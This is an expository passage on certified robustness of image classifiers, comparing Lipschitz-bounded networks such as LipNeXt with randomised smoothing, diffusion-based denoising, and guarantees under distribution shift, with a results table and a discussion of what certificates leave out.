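At a radius of 1, LipNeXt clearly improves on the earlier network, although that network was far smaller. At 36/255, it certifies only half a point more than BRONet, a convolutional network with less than a twentieth as many parameters. BRONet was trained with extra generated images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Within LipNeXt, making the network four times wider raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0% in tests on 400 ImageNet classes.

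LipNeXt is closer to a CNN than Hu and colleagues' label, "convolution-free", suggests. Each block mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix, moves a quarter of them one pixel up, down, left or right, and mixes them again. The same learned matrices apply at every position. Together, these steps form a 3 × 3 convolution with wrap-around edges, whose filters can use only the centre and its four nearest neighbours. Removing the shifts lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.0% to 62.2%.

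LipNeXt uses shifts because of a theorem about filters that process a single channel. With wrap-around edges and a stride of 1, such a filter preserves the length of its input only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. It can then only move the image and perhaps reverse its sign. LipNeXt departs most from convolution by adding a learned number at each position in every block, which breaks exact translation equivariance.

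### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing puts no restriction on the architecture. It turns a base network f into a new classifier, whose answer is the class that f gives most often when the image has random Gaussian noise added. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, certified an image like this:

1. Run f on a small number of noisy copies to pick the most frequent class.
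2. Run f on 100,000 fresh copies, with noise of standard deviation σ, and count how often that class appears.
3. Calculate a lower bound p on the class's true probability that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If p is above one half, return the class with a certified l2 radius. Otherwise, abstain.

The radius is

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64. A more general formula is R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), where q is an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up class.

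This is the formula that Ford and colleagues used to predict the distance to a CNN's nearest error, with an error rate of 1 − p. Cohen and colleagues instead proved a guarantee for the smoothed classifier, because a flat boundary is the worst case. Of all base networks that give the class with probability p, the one whose probability falls fastest when the image moves by δ has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Its probability becomes

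Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ )

In the worst case, a change of length 0.3 lowers the probability in the example from 0.9 to 0.75, and a change of length 0.64 lowers it to one half. The probabilities alone can't justify a larger radius, because the flat-boundary network would be a counterexample.

Randomized smoothing also gives a Lipschitz bound. Brau and colleagues explain that Φ⁻¹ of the smoothed probability has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, whatever the base network is. The noise limits the Lipschitz constant here, as orthogonal layers do in LipNeXt.

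More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the image. Using ResNet-50s on ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at radius 0.5, 37% at radius 1 and only 12% at radius 3, with clean accuracies of 67%, 57% and 44% respectively. The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, p is only about 0.99993 and R can't exceed 3.8σ.

In theory f can be any network, but one trained only on clean images gives almost useless certificates because it handles heavy noise badly. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists this and the computation needed for sampling as the two main limitations of randomized smoothing. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with up to 100,000 samples each takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours, or nearly two minutes per image. Most studies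 therefore certify 1,000 images or fewer.

A system can recover some clean accuracy by using smoothing for only some images. *Robust and Accurate* (2022) uses a selection rule to send each image to either an accurate EfficientNet or a ResNet-50 used for certification. On ImageNet, one setting gave 59.8% clean accuracy and certified 37.2% of images at radius 1. Another gave higher clean accuracy, 74.2%, but certified only 31.4% of images.

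The largest improvement came from removing the noise before classification. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues passed the noisy copies through a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, and then through a vision transformer. They certified 71% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5 and 54% at radius 1. Some later versions run the diffusion model many times per copy, and one took 52 minutes to certify a single image with 10,000 samples.

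Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, trained a single network to handle both denoising and classification. They first taught it to represent differently noised versions of a picture in the same way, then fine-tuned it on labeled noisy images. On ImageNet, its certified accuracy was 5.3 points higher on average than that of diffusion-based smoothing, and up to 11.6 points higher at large radii, with about one eighty-fifth of the computation. Accuracy was still rising with network size at the largest size they tested.

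### Comparing the guarantees

Some of the results side by side, with accuracies in per cent:

| Network | Dataset | Norm and radius | Clean | Certified | Work to certify an image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer CNN (Melis and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | l∞, 2/255 | 79.2 | 65.1 | a verifier's search, sometimes many minutes |
| LipNeXt, 512 million parameters, with generated images | CIFAR-10 | l2, 36/255 | 92.7 | 81.7 | one pass |
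| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | ImageNet | l2, 1 | 41.0 | 22.4 | one pass |
| Smoothed ResNet-50 (Cohen and colleagues) | ImageNet | l2, 1 | 57 | 37 | 100,000 passes |

The two CIFAR-10 rows cover different changes, so they don't show that LipNeXt is more robust. The l2 guarantee covers a change of 36 brightness steps to a single value, which the l∞ guarantee doesn't. The l∞ guarantee covers a change of two steps to every value at once, which has an l2 length of about 0.43, three times the l2 row's limit of 36/255.

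The ImageNet rows do share a norm and a radius. Smoothing a ResNet-50 from 2015 gives a certified accuracy 15 points higher than LipNeXt's, with far fewer parameters and higher clean accuracy. But LipNeXt needs no sampling, and its guarantee is deterministic, while smoothing's holds with 99.9% confidence. Hu and colleagues consider even that small chance of a false certificate unacceptable in security-critical uses. Many other uses could tolerate it, but smoothing's 100,000 passes through the network take too long for a vehicle that has to react within a fraction of a second.

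Speed matters even more when a network labels every pixel. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) presents a Lipschitz-bounded CNN for street scenes. Certifying its output on a 1,024 × 1,024 image takes less than a tenth of a second, while smoothing takes about 600 times as long to produce comparable certificates.

### What a certificate leaves out

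Like a verifier's proof, a certificate shows that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. It also doesn't cover changes larger than the radius, and many harmless changes are much larger. Brightening a 224 × 224 photograph by ten steps is a change with an l2 length of about 15. The largest radius in the table is 1, which allows a change of only two thirds of a step if it is spread evenly over the image. Fog, a different camera or a one-pixel shift will usually change the image by much more than this radius too.

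Finally, software can compute a wrong guarantee from a correct theorem. A common method of estimating a layer's largest singular value approaches it from below, so stopping early gives an L that is too small and a radius that is too large. Brau and colleagues describe a check that found exploitable faults in one published certifier. In one demonstration, it certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius within which adversarial examples existed. They also note that LipNeXt trains with reduced numerical precision, so its guarantee depends on the arithmetic of the whole process.

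### Guarantees under distribution shift

Some guarantees cover a whole collection of images instead of one image at a time. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, 2022) gives a guarantee for shifts that keep the Wasserstein distance between the old and new distributions within a limit. This distance is the smallest average amount that images would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Because the limit applies to an average, some images can change a lot as long as others change little.

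The method randomises each input within a family of transformations, such as changes of hue, brightness or saturation, so that the model's chance of being right changes gradually as the transformation changes. Suppose that chance can fall by at most 0.2 for each unit of distance between the original and new images. If accuracy is 80% on the original images and the average distance is 0.5, accuracy on the new ones must be at least 70%, provided the correct labels stay the same. The bound holds for both natural and adversarial shifts.

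This guarantee covers only distribution shifts that the chosen distance can describe. An engineer could use it if a camera's colours drift by a known amount. For X-rays from a new hospital, nobody knows the distance in advance. Measuring it would require samples from that hospital, and if those samples were labelled, the hospital's staff could estimate the network's accuracy without the guarantee.
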